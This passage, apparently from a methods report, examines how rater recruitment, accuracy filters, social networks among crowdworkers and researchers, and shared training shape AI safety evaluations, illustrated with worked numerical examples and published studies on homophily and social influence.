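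On the platforms, clients also look at a worker's record. The clients Rothschild and colleagues interviewed required an approval rating (roughly the share of past work that other clients had accepted) of at least 95%, 98% or 99%, and at least 50, 100 or 1,000 completed tasks. A threshold of 1,000 excludes all newcomers, including careful ones. Some clients hired only "Master" workers, a title Amazon gives for long and successful service. One client saw Masters as an elite and avoided them to get a broad cross-section of workers.

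Some safety evaluations need experts. Ganguli and colleagues doubted that some of their crowdworkers could judge whether a model's bomb-making instructions would work. Ahmad and colleagues expect the problem to grow as models become more capable, because fewer people will know enough to judge the risk of their output. But requiring a PhD in virology also selects for people who went to similar universities and read the same journals. Work with classified information narrows the pool further, because a US security clearance normally requires citizenship and a background check. There may be very few virologists with a clearance to choose from.

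Pay affects both who joins and how they work. GIZ cites press reports that contractors in the United States earned about $15 an hour for work on ChatGPT, while workers in Kenya earned less than $2 for similar work. Few pharmacists would rate chatbot replies for either wage, so a panel like the one that judged the lithium reply will rarely include one. Payment per task also rewards speed. Some of Ganguli and colleagues' crowdworkers repeatedly filled in a template that asked for an insulting term, starting with a given letter, for some group. People may also leave because of the work itself. Ahmad and colleagues note that red-teaming can harm the people who do it, and that this is a particular concern for members of marginalized groups. If those people quit first, the pool loses the raters and red-teamers who may know most about the abuse being tested for.

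### Removing raters who disagree

After the ratings come in, evaluators often discard some of them. Rothschild and colleagues describe clients who treated the most common answer as correct and rejected work that differed from it. Other clients compared workers' answers with gold labels, and one had written those labels personally. GIZ reports that data workers often have to keep their accuracy at 98% or 99%, and may lose their jobs or have to work extra hours if they fall short.

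The argument for such filters is that careless work is common enough to matter. Clients told Rothschild and colleagues about workers who clicked at random to collect the fee, and some clients suspected bots. The rater in Aroyo and colleagues' study who contradicted thousands of their own earlier answers can't have been giving a considered minority opinion. Keeping every rater doesn't protect minority views if the evaluator can't distinguish them from noise.

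Suppose ten raters judge 20 replies as safe or unsafe. Sixteen have an obvious answer, and the other four reassure the user about a dangerous drug combination, as the lithium reply did. Seven raters get the obvious replies right but mark the four drug replies safe. Two have worked in a pharmacy and get all 20 right. The tenth clicks without reading and agrees with the majority on eight of the obvious replies and two of the drug replies.

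Compared with the majority, the seven raters score 100%, the two pharmacy workers 80%, and the careless rater 50%. The evaluator can keep everyone, drop raters who score below 70%, or drop those who score below 90%:

| Rule | Raters left | Average agreement between two raters | Correct majority labels | Replies with a dissenting vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everyone | 10 | 84% | 16 of 20 | 12, including the 4 dangerous ones |
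| Drop below 70% | 9 | 92% | 16 of 20 | 4, all dangerous |
| Drop below 90% | 7 | 100% | 16 of 20 | 0 |

Dropping only the careless rater is a clear improvement, because the remaining dissent falls on exactly the four replies that the evaluator should look at again. The stricter rule raises agreement to 100% by removing the two best raters, which leaves no sign of a problem in the data. The majority labels are the same in all three cases, so an evaluator who keeps only those labels would never notice what the filter had removed.

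Gold labels fix this only if the people who write them know more than the majority. If pharmacologists write the labels, the two pharmacy workers score 100%, and the stricter rule removes the seven who missed the danger. If staff who know nothing about the drugs write them, the result is the same as with the majority vote. Whether to drop raters also depends on the target. If the policy requires only a disclaimer, the evaluator has good reason to discard the pharmacy workers' labels, though she would do well to ask them what they saw. If the target is a population's view, dropping people for disagreeing biases the estimate.

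Some filters depend much less on the rater's opinions. A typical attention check tells the rater which option to pick, so only someone who isn't reading will fail it. But one client wrote checks so difficult that workers called the client an "evil genius", and such checks probably remove careful people too.

A strict accuracy requirement can suppress disagreement even if no rater is removed. If the requirement is 98%, a rater can differ from the answer key on at most two items in 100. If the key is wrong about three drug replies, a rater who gets all 100 items right scores 97% and fails. GIZ reports that in some workplaces, workers who miss performance targets can lose bonuses that make up 50% to 70% of their pay. A rater in that position has a strong incentive to guess the answer the key's authors want and give it, even when she knows it is wrong.

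When a client on a platform rejects a worker's answers because they differ from the majority's, her approval rating falls, and she may no longer qualify for work from other clients who require a rating of 98% or 99%. Rothschild and colleagues add that some clients reject good work to avoid paying. The rating doesn't show why a client rejected the work, so other clients can't tell whether their filter is excluding careless workers or workers who were right when the majority was wrong.

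## Who is connected to whom among raters and evaluators?

Evaluators often recruit through people they already know. A red-team leader asks a former colleague for names, or a crowdworker tells a friend that a task pays well. Research on how social networks form predicts fairly clearly that new recruits will resemble the people who brought them in, and that this resemblance will take many rounds of recruitment to fade.

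### Why similar people know each other

McPherson, Smith-Lovin and Cook (2001) reviewed the sociological research on homophily, the tendency of people to associate with others like themselves, in *Birds of a feather*. They found that race and ethnicity divide personal networks most strongly, followed by age, religion, education, occupation and gender, in roughly that order. Information that travels through personal contacts therefore tends to stay among similar people, whether it is news of a vacancy on a red team or the knowledge that ibuprofen is dangerous for people on lithium.

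Similar people may connect because they meet more often or because they prefer each other. A toxicologist who goes to toxicology conferences will mostly know toxicologists, even if she would be just as happy to befriend a lawyer. Another toxicologist might meet as many lawyers as toxicologists but keep in touch mainly with the toxicologists. Their lists of contacts would look much the same.

Currarini, Jackson and Pin (2009), in *Identifying Sources of Racial Homophily in High School Friendship Networks*, separated the two causes with a model of how students meet and choose friends. They found that students preferred friends of their own race and also met people of their own race more often than that race's share of the school would predict. One clue to the preference is that members of larger groups have more friends per person, a pattern the same economists discuss in *An Economic Model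 of Friendship* (2009). Group size shouldn't affect how many friends students make if they don't care about race. But if they prefer their own race, members of a small group meet fewer of the people they most want as friends, so they gain less from looking and stop sooner.

*From Acquaintances to Friends* (van der Schaar and Zhang, 2015) models people who can't see at first how similar a new acquaintance is. They find out by interacting, keep the people who seem similar and drop the rest. Their mistakes can leave them with more varied contacts than they would have chosen with full information. Van der Schaar and Zhang suggest that online networks may be more mixed than offline ones because of these mistakes.

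People's contacts may also become more varied the longer they stay in a field. *Homophily and Long-Run Integration in Social Networks* (Bramoullé, Currarini and colleagues, 2012) models newcomers who make their first contacts through meetings biased toward people like themselves, then find more through the contacts they have. Over time, their contacts come to resemble the whole population, provided that this later search is unbiased. That is a strong assumption, and the paper's empirical example is citations between physics papers rather than friendships. But if the result carries over, a newcomer to a field would give less varied referrals than someone who has been in it for decades.

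### Homophily beyond what group sizes produce

A count of ties between similar people can be misleading. If 90% of a contractor's raters are under 35 and they befriend each other without regard to age, about 90% of a young rater's friends there will still be under 35. Researchers therefore compare observed ties with those that group sizes alone would produce.

Let q be the share of people who belong to some group. If ties ignore the group, each end of a tie belongs to a member with probability q, and the share of ties that join a member to a non-member is

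expected cross-group share = 2q(1 − q)

If a group makes up 30% of a pool and ties form at random, 42% of ties should cross the group boundary. If only 20% do, the pool is homophilous. To test whether chance could explain the difference, researchers can keep the network fixed, shuffle the group labels many times, and count how often the cross-group share is as low as the real one.

Since this test lumps members and non-members together, it can miss a group whose members stick together while everyone else mixes freely. An alternative is to look only at the members' ties. Let H be the share of these that lead to other members. The sociologist James Coleman proposed an index that compares H with q:

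index = (H − q) / (1 − q)

The index is 0 if members form ties without regard to group membership and 1 if they know only each other. If the group is 30% of the pool and 86% of its members' ties are with other members, the index is (0.86 − 0.30)/0.70 = 0.8.

### What referrals do to a pool

Suppose that a population consists of two groups, with 70% of people in group A and 30% in group B. An evaluator's first recruits all belong to A. Each of them names someone of their own group with probability 0.8, and otherwise someone drawn at random from the population. The new recruits then do the same, and so on. (Members of B end up naming another member of B 86% of the time, which is the case in the last example, so Coleman's index for these referrals is 0.8.)

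If b is B's share of one wave of recruits, its share of the next wave is 0.8b + 0.2 × 0.3. Starting from zero, this gives

B's share of wave t = 0.3 × (1 − 0.8ᵗ)

| Wave | B's share if people name their own group with probability 0.8 | B's share if the probability is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| First recruits | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 6% | 15% |
| 2 | 11% | 23% |
| 3 | 15% | 26% |
| 5 | 20% | 29% |
| 10 | 27% | 30% |

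The share does approach 30%, but only after more waves than most evaluators will run. If an evaluator starts with ten people and everyone names two more, she has 150 people after three waves. Since the early waves count too, about 17 of the 150 belong to B, compared with 45 if she had drawn all 150 at random. The tenth wave, when the share is close to 30%, would alone add over 10,000 people. The calculation also assumes that members of A and B refer equally many people, and that the evaluator accepts people from both groups equally often. If a filter removes members of B more often, as some of the approval ratings and gold labels in the previous section could, the share may never reach 30%.

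Survey researchers call this kind of recruitment *snowball sampling*. Cantone and Tomaselli (2022), in *Hybrid Probabilistic-Snowball Sampling Design*, explain that any correlation between recruiters and recruits makes the final sample depend on who came first. They propose choosing the first people at random. In the example, if B averages 30% of the first recruits, it also averages 30% of every later wave. A survey of current and former smokers in Geneva did roughly this. The researchers wrote to 3,300 randomly chosen residents and asked those who had never smoked to pass the questionnaire to someone who had. They received 578 questionnaires directly and 566 through referrals, and the two groups differed only slightly.

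Choosing the starting points at random removes the bias on average, but any single draw can still be unbalanced, and referrals carry that imbalance into later waves. In the example's chain, the group memberships of two people k steps apart have a correlation of 0.8ᵏ. A single chain of 100 people, even with a randomly chosen first member, therefore measures B's share about as precisely as 12 people picked independently. Many short chains are better than one long one. Cantone and Tomaselli simulated 8,000 surveys and found that, without further correction, their design did slightly better than a smaller random sample only if homophily was fairly low.

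In a related method, *respondent-driven sampling*, researchers ask each respondent how many people they know in the target population. They can then give less weight to respondents with many acquaintances, who are more likely to be referred. But Cantone and Tomaselli cite research showing that these counts aren't enough to remove the bias when people strongly favour recruits like themselves.

#### Referred workers on oDesk

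The best experimental evidence on referrals in online work comes from *Why the Referential Treatment* (Pallais and Sands, 2015). In 2013, Pallais and Sands hired low-wage workers in the Philippines through oDesk, a freelance site that later became Upwork, and asked each to recommend up to three other oDesk workers. They paid nothing for referrals and asked only for highly qualified people who would do a good job. They also invited a random sample of other low-wage Filipino workers to apply.

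The referrals came from a small social circle. Every worker referred was in the Philippines, although oDesk had over 2.5 million workers worldwide. Referrers said they knew 57% of the people they named "extremely well", and were in touch with about a third of them more than once a day. A referrer and the person she referred were more likely than pairs of strangers in the same experiment to share a gender, a city and a past employer, and their wages were closer. For each extra dollar an hour that a referrer asked Pallais and Sands for, the person she referred asked for about 37 cents more on average. These figures may understate how similar such pairs usually are, because Pallais and Sands excluded anyone who had ever worked in the same room as her referrer.

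However, the referred workers also performed better. Four months later, Pallais and Sands offered everyone a new five-day job answering questions about musicians' Twitter accounts. It came from a seemingly unrelated company, to which no one had referred them. The previously referred workers who took the job handed in work on 76% of days, about 11 percentage points more than the others, and were 20 points more likely to apply for further work. The workers' résumés didn't explain either difference. But people referred by the least diligent fifth of referrers did worse than workers who hadn't been referred.

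An evaluator who has had trouble with raters clicking at random therefore has a good reason to hire through referrals. It is less clear that referred raters judge better when they do the work. In the Twitter job, they answered only slightly more questions correctly, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They did clearly better on an earlier task about airline flights. Both tasks involved looking up answers. Neither required workers to notice harms that their friends would miss, where similarity between referrer and recruit would be a drawback.

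### The network behind Mechanical Turk

Clients on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, which supplied most of the red-teamers in Anthropic's 2022 exercise, deal with each worker separately and can't see who knows whom. For *The Crowd is a Collaborative Network* (2016), Gray, Ali and colleagues investigated these connections by studying four crowdwork platforms, surveying 1,364 workers in India and the United States, and interviewing 118 people in India, often in their homes. Workers helped each other open accounts and collect their pay, passed on news of good tasks and reliable clients, and sometimes did tasks together. Signing up meant handing over financial details, and a friend's help reassured people that the site wasn't a scam. Friends therefore influenced who joined the pool before any evaluator screened the workers.

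Interviews are good at showing what workers do for each other but not how common it is. Gray and colleagues also found some of their interviewees through forums and other workers' referrals, so they probably had more contacts than most. In *The Communication Network Within the Crowd*, Yin, Gray and colleagues (2016) set out to map the whole network. In August and September 2015, they posted a $1 task open to every worker on Mechanical Turk. Each worker chose a nickname, answered questions about herself, and swapped nicknames with other workers she knew. Entering a nickname added a tie to a map, where she could then read about other workers. Yin and colleagues didn't pay per tie, so workers had no financial reason to invent ties.

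The 10,354 workers who took part may have been nearly everyone active at the time. Only 1,389 of them (13.4%) had a tie to another worker. The connected workers had 7.6 ties on average, but half had two or fewer, and one had 321. About 72% of them belonged to a single cluster, in which everyone was linked directly or through other workers. Most ties depended on a handful of online forums where workers discuss tasks, and 86% of connected pairs communicated only there.

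The table gives Yin and colleagues' figures for connected workers, with Coleman's index worked out from them.

| Group | Share of connected workers (q) | Share of members' ties that stay in the group (H) | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives in the United States | 86% | 94% | 0.60 |
| Lives in India | 13% | 58% | 0.52 |
| Uses the forum TurkerNation | 14% | 62% | 0.56 |
| Uses the forum MTurkGrind | 28% | 65% | 0.51 |
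| Uses Reddit's forum for good tasks | 48% | 70% | 0.42 |
| Uses Facebook groups | 10% | 45% | 0.39 |
| Uses the forum MTurkForum | 23% | 28% | 0.06 |

American workers had the highest share of ties within their own group, mostly because there were so many of them. Indian workers were only 13% of connected workers, but more than half of their ties were to other Indian workers. Connected Indian workers had, on average, 78% of their contacts in India. This per-person average is higher than the share of ties because the Indian workers with the most contacts had a larger share of their contacts abroad.

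The Facebook groups show how a test can miss homophily. Of all ties, 17% were between a user of these groups and a non-user, just below the 18% expected from group sizes, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. But users had about 12 ties each, compared with an average of 7.6. Their many ties to non-users kept the cross-group share high, even though they also had far more ties to each other than expected for 10% of the people.

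Workers with similar experience were also slightly more likely to be in contact. Ties between workers with different lengths of experience made up 81% of the total, compared with the 84% expected from group sizes alone. Workers who did similar types of tasks also tended to know each other. But Yin and colleagues found no strong, consistent homophily by age, gender or education, which is surprising because all three are prominent in McPherson and colleagues' ranking. One possible reason is that people on forums often use pseudonyms, so a worker may not know how old her contacts are, which would fit van der Schaar and Zhang's model. The survey didn't ask about race or religion, two of the three strongest divides in the ranking, so it can't show whether those divides exist among crowdworkers.

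#### How often two raters know each other

With 5,268 ties among 10,354 workers, two workers picked at random had about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being in contact. An evaluator who could draw raters at random from the whole site could mostly ignore the ties between them, but in practice she gets whoever takes the task first. Yin and colleagues found that connected workers tended to reach their task earlier than the rest, and that those who came early had more ties. A well-paid rating task that fills within an hour may therefore attract an unusually well-connected group. Yin and colleagues also warn that workers tend to recruit people like themselves, so the workers on a task aren't an independent sample of those on the site.

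Hiring filters can have a similar effect. Connected workers were more likely to have Amazon's "Master" title (11.4%, compared with 6.9% of unconnected workers) and had slightly higher approval ratings. By these figures, an evaluator who hires only Masters would raise the share of connected workers from 13% to about 20%.

The map also leaves out one-way contact. Of the workers without ties, 55.5% regularly used a forum, where they could read a post about a task without knowing its author. Many members of Reddit's forum had a large number of contacts who didn't know each other, which suggests that people used it to broadcast news of good tasks. A single post about how to rate chatbot replies could reach hundreds of raters whom the map shows as isolated. The next section discusses whether reading it would change their ratings.

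Some real ties are surely missing too, since a tie was recorded only if both workers took part and exchanged nicknames. The task may also have created a few contacts. The larger uncertainty is whether a network from 2015 resembles today's pools. Raters in an outsourcing firm's office, like many of the data workers described in the previous section, meet every day and have the same supervisors, so far more than 13% of them must have a tie to a colleague. Even on Mechanical Turk, workers outside the United States relied much more on private conversations than on forums, and more often talked about daily life.

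### Safety researchers and ethics researchers

The best-known divide among researchers is between AI safety, which deals mainly with systems that escape human control or cause catastrophes, and AI ethics, which deals mainly with bias, privacy and other present harms. If people in the two fields rarely work together, a safety team that recruits through its contacts will tend to miss ethics researchers, such as those who study discrimination.

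*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) uses co-authorship to measure the divide between the two fields. Roytburg and Miller searched 102,329 papers from 12 conferences held between 2020 and 2025 for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, then had a language model discard irrelevant papers. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 people. A paper counts as pure safety or pure ethics if all its keywords come from one list, and as mixed otherwise. They labelled authors the same way, by combining their papers' scores. They then drew a network of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers and linked those who had written together.

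They report that 83.1% of collaborations were between authors on the same side. Of the collaborations that involved a safety author, 73.5% were with another safety author, and the figure for ethics was 68.2%. They don't give the percentage that group sizes alone would produce. The three figures are consistent if every collaboration counted was between authors who each belonged to one of the two sides. In that case, random mixing would put about 51% of collaborations within the same side, and the excess would be about 0.66 on Coleman's scale, slightly more than for country on Mechanical Turk.

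The 83% has two problems. First, 51% of the authors in the network were mixed, and it isn't clear how Roytburg and Miller assigned them to a side. They can't have used the pure labels alone, because an author with only pure safety papers can't have co-written one with an author who has only pure ethics papers. Second, co-authors' labels depend partly on the same papers. If two people have two papers each and wrote one of them together, that paper is half of the evidence for each label. Their labels would match more often than chance even if they had chosen each other without regard to field. Roytburg and Miller test their result by shuffling the labels among authors, but this also removes the built-in match, so the test can't separate it from real homophily. It would be better to label the authors in each pair by the papers they did not write together.

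The divide looks smaller on their other measures. Only 16.9% of pairs with one safety and one ethics author were connected within five co-authorship steps, compared with 21.5% when the field labels were random. But the figure was 15.0% for pairs of ethics authors and 23.6% for pairs of safety authors. Ethics researchers were therefore about as far from each other as from safety researchers, while safety researchers formed a tighter group. Within seven steps, the difference between same-field and cross-field pairs was no longer statistically significant.

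Roytburg and Miller also emphasise how few people connect the fields. The 1% of authors with the most co-authors lie on 58% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers. But the figure is still 53% when the labels are shuffled, so most of this concentration comes from the network's general shape, in which a few very prolific people connect almost everyone. The prolific authors do seem to work across the divide more than others, because removing the 400 with the most co-authors raises the same-side share from 83% to 91%.

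The co-authorship map covers only people who publish at academic conferences. It leaves out preprints and companies' technical reports, and therefore many people who test models for a living. It also misses other ties, since two researchers who have never written a paper together may still read each other's work or recommend each other for jobs. The map is most relevant to an evaluator who looks for experts among her own co-authors. If she works on safety, she will probably find other safety researchers, and a prolific colleague who has published in both fields may be her best way to reach anyone else.

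## Do contact and shared training make judgements more alike?

A tie between two raters matters to an evaluation only if it changes the judgements they record. When hundreds of crowdworkers read a forum post that says any reply with a disclaimer should pass, some will follow it and others will ignore it. The statistician Morris DeGroot published the standard mathematical model of such influence in 1974. In the model, each person starts with an estimate and in every round replaces it with a weighted average of their own estimate and their contacts' estimates.

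### Repeated averaging

Suppose two equally large groups of raters estimate the probability that a chatbot's reply would harm someone. The estimates vary within each group, but group A averages 0.2 and group B averages 0.8. In every round, each rater revises her estimate, giving 90% of the weight to her own group's average and 10% to the other group's.

After one round, everyone in A has the same estimate, 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.26, and everyone in B is at 0.74. The differences within each group have vanished. The gap between the groups shrinks much more slowly:

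new gap = (0.9 − 0.1) × old gap

It falls from 0.6 to 0.48, then 0.38, and is still 0.31 after three rounds. An evaluator who hires only from A at that point will get a unanimous panel, and she won't be able to tell from its scores that B exists.

| Weight on own group | Gap after 3 rounds | Rounds until the gap is below 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 1 |
| 70% | 0.04 | 3 |
| 90% | 0.31 | 12 |
| 99% | 0.56 | 123 |

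Golub and Jackson (2008), in *How Homophily Affects Learning and Diffusion in Networks*, prove that large random networks take longer to approach consensus the more people favour contacts of their own type (homophily). Once everyone has at least a modest number of contacts, having more in the same proportions doesn't speed this up. Someone with nine friends of her own type and one of another gets 10% of her influence from outside her type, as does someone with eighteen and two. Golub and Jackson also simulated people repeatedly averaging their friends' opinions on real friendship networks from more than 80 high schools, and convergence slowed with homophily much as they had predicted.

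Homophily doesn't slow every kind of communication. Golub and Jackson find that when people pass a message on to everyone they know, it crosses a homophilous network about as fast as a mixed one, and it spreads faster when people have more contacts. So a rule of thumb about disclaimers could quickly reach a whole pool of raters while groups still disagreed about difficult replies.

More contact brings the groups' estimates closer together, but averaging does not remove an error that both groups share. If everyone's starting estimate is too low by 0.1, the groups begin at 0.1 and 0.7 instead of 0.2 and 0.8, and move towards 0.4 instead of 0.5. Each person's weights add up to 1, so lowering every estimate by 0.1 also lowers every weighted average by 0.1.

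Feedback doesn't necessarily fix this. *(Failure of the) Wisdom of the crowds in an endogenous opinion dynamics* (Eger, 2018) models people who discuss a series of topics, learn the truth about each one afterwards, and then put more trust in whoever came close. If some of them start out biased, the group generally settles on a mixture of biased and unbiased opinions, which can be far from the truth if enough people are biased. Biased people sometimes land near the truth too, and they gain trust when they do.

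#### What contact does to the effective number of raters

Contact makes raters' errors more correlated, but this does not necessarily make their average worse. If 25 raters with independent errors repeatedly average their answers with each other until they agree, the effective number of raters drops to 1 because they all give the same answer. That answer is as precise as the average of the original 25. But the evaluator loses the spread of answers, which she could have used to estimate a margin of error and identify the items that raters found hard.

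The average gets worse if some raters have far more influence than others. When people weight all their contacts equally, each person's influence on the final consensus is proportional to her number of contacts. If workers in one cluster on the 2015 map of Mechanical Turk had averaged their opinions this way, the best-connected worker's opinion would have counted about 42 times as much as that of a worker with the average number of contacts.

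A rater's influence also depends on how stubborn they are. Suppose a panel of five discusses the lithium reply, which deserves a harm score of 8. Four raters score it 4, and a pharmacist scores it 8. In each round, each of the four gives half the weight to their own score and half to the average of the others, but the pharmacist gives 90% to her own. The average starts at 4.8, and the panel eventually agrees on 6.2. If the stubborn rater instead scores the reply 0, the average starts at 3.2 and ends at 1.8. In this model, contact therefore improves the panel's average if the stubborn raters tend to be right.

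### What happened when people saw each other's estimates

In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011), Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues put 144 students in Zurich into groups of 12 and asked them six factual questions, such as how many murders were registered in Switzerland in 2006. The students sat in separate cubicles, answered each question five times, and earned money for every estimate within 40% of the truth, with more for closer ones. Between rounds, they saw none of the others' answers on two questions, the group's average on another two, and every member's estimates on the remaining two.

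When students could see other people's answers, their estimates converged strongly. The group's collective error fell slightly, especially when they saw the average, but not significantly. The true answer also moved towards the edge of the group's range. On average, bracketing it took about one more person's estimate on each side of the middle than when the students worked alone. The students who saw others' answers also became more confident relative to those who didn't.

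Collective error equals average individual error minus diversity, so if diversity falls and collective error doesn't change, average individual error must have fallen. *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds* (Becker, 2018) makes this point and cites a reanalysis of the Zurich data, which confirmed that the typical student got closer to the truth by seeing the others' answers. An evaluator who wanted only the group's average would have gained little from letting the students see each other's answers, and would have lost most of the visible disagreement.

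Becker also argues that the Zurich experiment was too small to detect an improvement in the group's accuracy. *Network dynamics of social influence in the wisdom of crowds* (Becker, Brackbill and Centola, 2017) reports a much larger experiment, with 1,360 people recruited online. The researchers put 1,040 of them into 26 networks of 40 and had the other 320 answer alone. Participants estimated quantities from pictures, such as the calories in a plate of food or the number of sweets in a jar. Everyone gave three estimates, and those in networks saw the average of their contacts' answers before the second and third. In half of the networks everyone had the same number of contacts, while in the rest one randomly chosen person had far more than anyone else.

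| | Equal networks | Networks with a central person | Working alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in the spread of estimates (standard deviation) | −43% | −42% | −3% |
| Error of the group's average | fell 10% | no reliable change | no significant change |

In the equal networks, the average individual error also fell by 23%, compared with 3% for people working alone. The groups improved because people who started close to the truth changed their estimates less, as the pharmacist did. This remained true after Becker accounted for accurate people already being closer to their contacts' average, which gave them less reason to move. In the other networks, groups got better or worse depending on whether the central person's first estimate pulled them towards the truth or away from it. The spread of the final estimates was almost the same in both kinds of network, so an evaluator couldn't have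 told from the level of agreement alone which groups had improved.

Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed these two experiments along with two others, with 2,885 participants in all. They conclude that whether equal or concentrated influence works better depends on the question. On questions where a few people guess far too high, those guesses dominate the plain average. Giving one random person extra weight then tends to help, because that person is unlikely to be one of the few. Equal influence does better on questions without such extreme guesses.

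Harm scores from 0 to 10 can't include absurdly high guesses, so Almaatouq and colleagues' results are a reason to prefer giving raters equal influence on these scores. Concentrating influence loses much of the benefit of a large panel. If 50 raters have independent errors and the final score gives a third of the weight to one of them and spreads the rest evenly over all 50, the panel is only about as accurate as 8 independent raters with equal weight. Adding more raters under the same weighting can never raise that number above 9.

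#### From murder statistics to safety ratings

Estimating calories is a favourable case for contact, because people know different things and someone is usually close to the answer. *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* explains that when a crowd starts out biased, contact concentrates its estimates around the biased value, which gives an impression of agreement. Raters who know nothing about lithium are such a crowd, so contact would draw their scores for the reply closer to 4, with no one arguing for 8.

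Raters are also under more pressure to agree than these participants were. Lorenz and colleagues describe the influence in their experiment as mild: participants saw anonymous numbers, heard no arguments, and earned nothing by agreeing with each other. A rater benefits from agreeing if her employer checks her answers against the majority's. Safety ratings are also often votes or categories, and often have no known answer that could be used to measure improvement. The experiments are good evidence that people move towards the judgements they see, but much weaker evidence about whether this would make a safety evaluation more or less accurate.

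### When similar contacts teach more

Homophily can delay agreement, but people may also learn more from someone whose situation resembles their own. Aybas and Jackson (2026), in *Social Learning with Endogenous Information and the Countervailing Effects of Homophily*, model this with a choice between a safe option and one that may or may not pay off, such as going to university. People see what friends in the previous generation chose and how it turned out. The risky option is free for some and costly for others. A person with high costs learns nothing from seeing it work for someone who had no costs, but learns a lot if that person's costs were also high.

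Similar friends are only useful if some of them have tried the risky option. If all of a newcomer's friends belong to a group whose members all play safe, the newcomer never finds out that the risky option works, and plays safe too. Aybas and Jackson call this *sample herding*.

Which effect wins depends on how many friends people have. In their simplest case there are two groups, greens and blues. A share π_g of greens and a share π_b of blues face costs. Blues try the risky option unless they see evidence against it, while greens with costs avoid it unless they see evidence for it. When the option is in fact worthwhile, more homophily among greens leads more of them to take it only if π_g is larger than π_b and the number of friends d satisfies

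d > log(1 − π_b/π_g) / log(1 − π_b)

Aybas and Jackson plot an example with π_g = 0.6 and π_b = 0.3, for which the threshold is about 1.9 friends. Solving their equation for greens who face costs gives the share who end up making the right choice:

| Friends per person | Half of friends are green | 90% of friends are green |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21% | 7% |
| 5 | 94% | 98% |

Homophily hurts badly in the sparse network and helps a little in the dense one. Aybas and Jackson point out that an earlier model by Ilan Lobel and Evan Sadler gave the opposite pattern. The available information was fixed in that model, whereas people produce it by trying things in Aybas and Jackson's.

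Red-teaming resembles the second situation, because testers learn which attacks work by trying them. A chemist who hears that another chemist got a model to reveal a synthesis route learns more from it than a lawyer would. But if no chemist she knows has tried attacks in Swahili, she may never learn that they work. By analogy, a red team might do best to mix specialists early on, while they are still finding out which attacks are worth trying, and group them by specialty later. Aybas and Jackson suggest a similar sequence for mentoring. The numbers from their model are at most a rough guide here, since it describes people choosing for themselves and red-teamers can also read each other's reports.

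In *Free Information Disrupts Even Bayesian Crowds*, Stein, Cruz and colleagues (2026) simulate a situation closer to that of raters who discuss a fixed set of replies. In the simulation, 100 people try to work out which of two claims is true. Each starts with one piece of evidence, which is right a little more often than wrong, and everyone knows how reliable each piece is. People meet in pairs, share up to a set number of pieces of evidence, and update their beliefs exactly as probability theory requires. They share their best evidence for each claim, and the number of pieces they share for a claim is proportional to how likely they currently think it is. Homophily here means a tendency to meet people who hold similar beliefs.

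Across 70,000 runs, homophily made the group less accurate on average, and this effect grew with the amount of evidence people could exchange. Exchanging a lot of evidence brought nearly everyone to the truth when people met at random, but split them into two confident camps when they mostly met people who already agreed with them. People whose first piece of evidence was misleading lost the most accuracy, because they met others in the same position and collected more evidence for the wrong claim.

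The simulated group still did better on average when its members exchanged evidence than when they didn't talk at all. Stein and colleagues object to unlimited exchange among like-minded people, and suggest that limiting it can help when homophily is strong. If even people who reason perfectly and share evidence honestly can end up in two camps, two groups of raters who firmly disagree about a reply may have heard different evidence, without either group being careless or stubborn.

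### Why agreement between friends doesn't prove influence

If friends in a pool rate replies more alike than strangers do, it is tempting to conclude that they influence each other. But friends would agree more even if they never discussed their work. Suppose half of the raters have worked in a pharmacy and mark the lithium reply unsafe with probability 0.9, while the rest do so with probability 0.1. Everyone votes independently. Two raters with the same background agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), and two with different backgrounds agree 18% of the time. If 90% of friendships join people with the same background, friends agree

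0.9 × 82% + 0.1 × 18% ≈ 76%

of the time, compared with 50% for pairs picked at random. Copying alone could produce the same figures. If friendships ignored background and one friend simply adopted the other's verdict in about half of them, friends would again agree about 76% of the time.

An evaluator who knew everyone's work history could compare friends with non-friends who have the same background. In the example without copying, both kinds of pair agree 82% of the time, so she would correctly conclude that friendship itself does not increase agreement. This works only if she has recorded the trait that makes them agree. Two raters might each know about lithium because a brother takes it, and might have met in a support group for relatives, but a questionnaire about age, gender and education would not record this.

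The statisticians Cosma Shalizi and Andrew Thomas showed in 2011 that if an unrecorded trait affects both who knows whom and how they behave, observing the network and the behaviour usually isn't enough to separate influence from similarity, even when researchers follow people over time. Suppose a firm retrains one rater on Monday and her friend on Thursday, and each then starts approving replies that contain disclaimers. In the records, the habit would seem to have spread from the first rater to her friend, although both got it from the trainer.

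The estimation experiments use random assignment to avoid the problem. Lorenz and colleagues randomly chose which questions each group would answer with information about the others' answers, and Becker and colleagues randomly chose who would have contacts. People with contacts therefore didn't differ systematically from people without them, so the extra convergence must have come from seeing other people's answers.

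For safety raters, the link between social ties and shared mistakes is an inference. The map of Mechanical Turk recorded who knew whom but didn't compare connected workers' mistakes. The estimation experiments created contact between people, but those people were not rating AI systems. Connected raters plausibly make more similar mistakes, both because they are more alike to begin with and because people move towards judgements they see. How much each contributes in a real pool of raters is unknown. A direct test would need data on the same raters' social ties and ratings, and a trustworthy set of correct answers.

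### One trainer, many raters

Raters who have never met can still make the same errors if they had the same trainer. Trainers explain what the written guidelines leave out, such as which disclaimers count. If a trainer gets one of these points wrong, everyone in the session learns the same mistake.

The number of trainers can matter more than the number of raters. Suppose 100 raters score replies from 0 to 10, and each has individual noise with a standard deviation of 2 points. Each trainer also passes on her own error to the raters she trains, with a standard deviation of 1 point across trainers. The errors of two raters then have a correlation of 0.2 if they share a trainer and are uncorrelated if they don't.

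| Trainers for 100 raters | Effective number of raters |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4.8 |
| 5 | 21 |
| 20 | 56 |

With one trainer, hiring another 900 raters would raise the effective number of raters only from 4.8 to just under 5. Adding trainers helps only if they make different errors, so five trainers who all learned the policy from the same manager may be little better than one.

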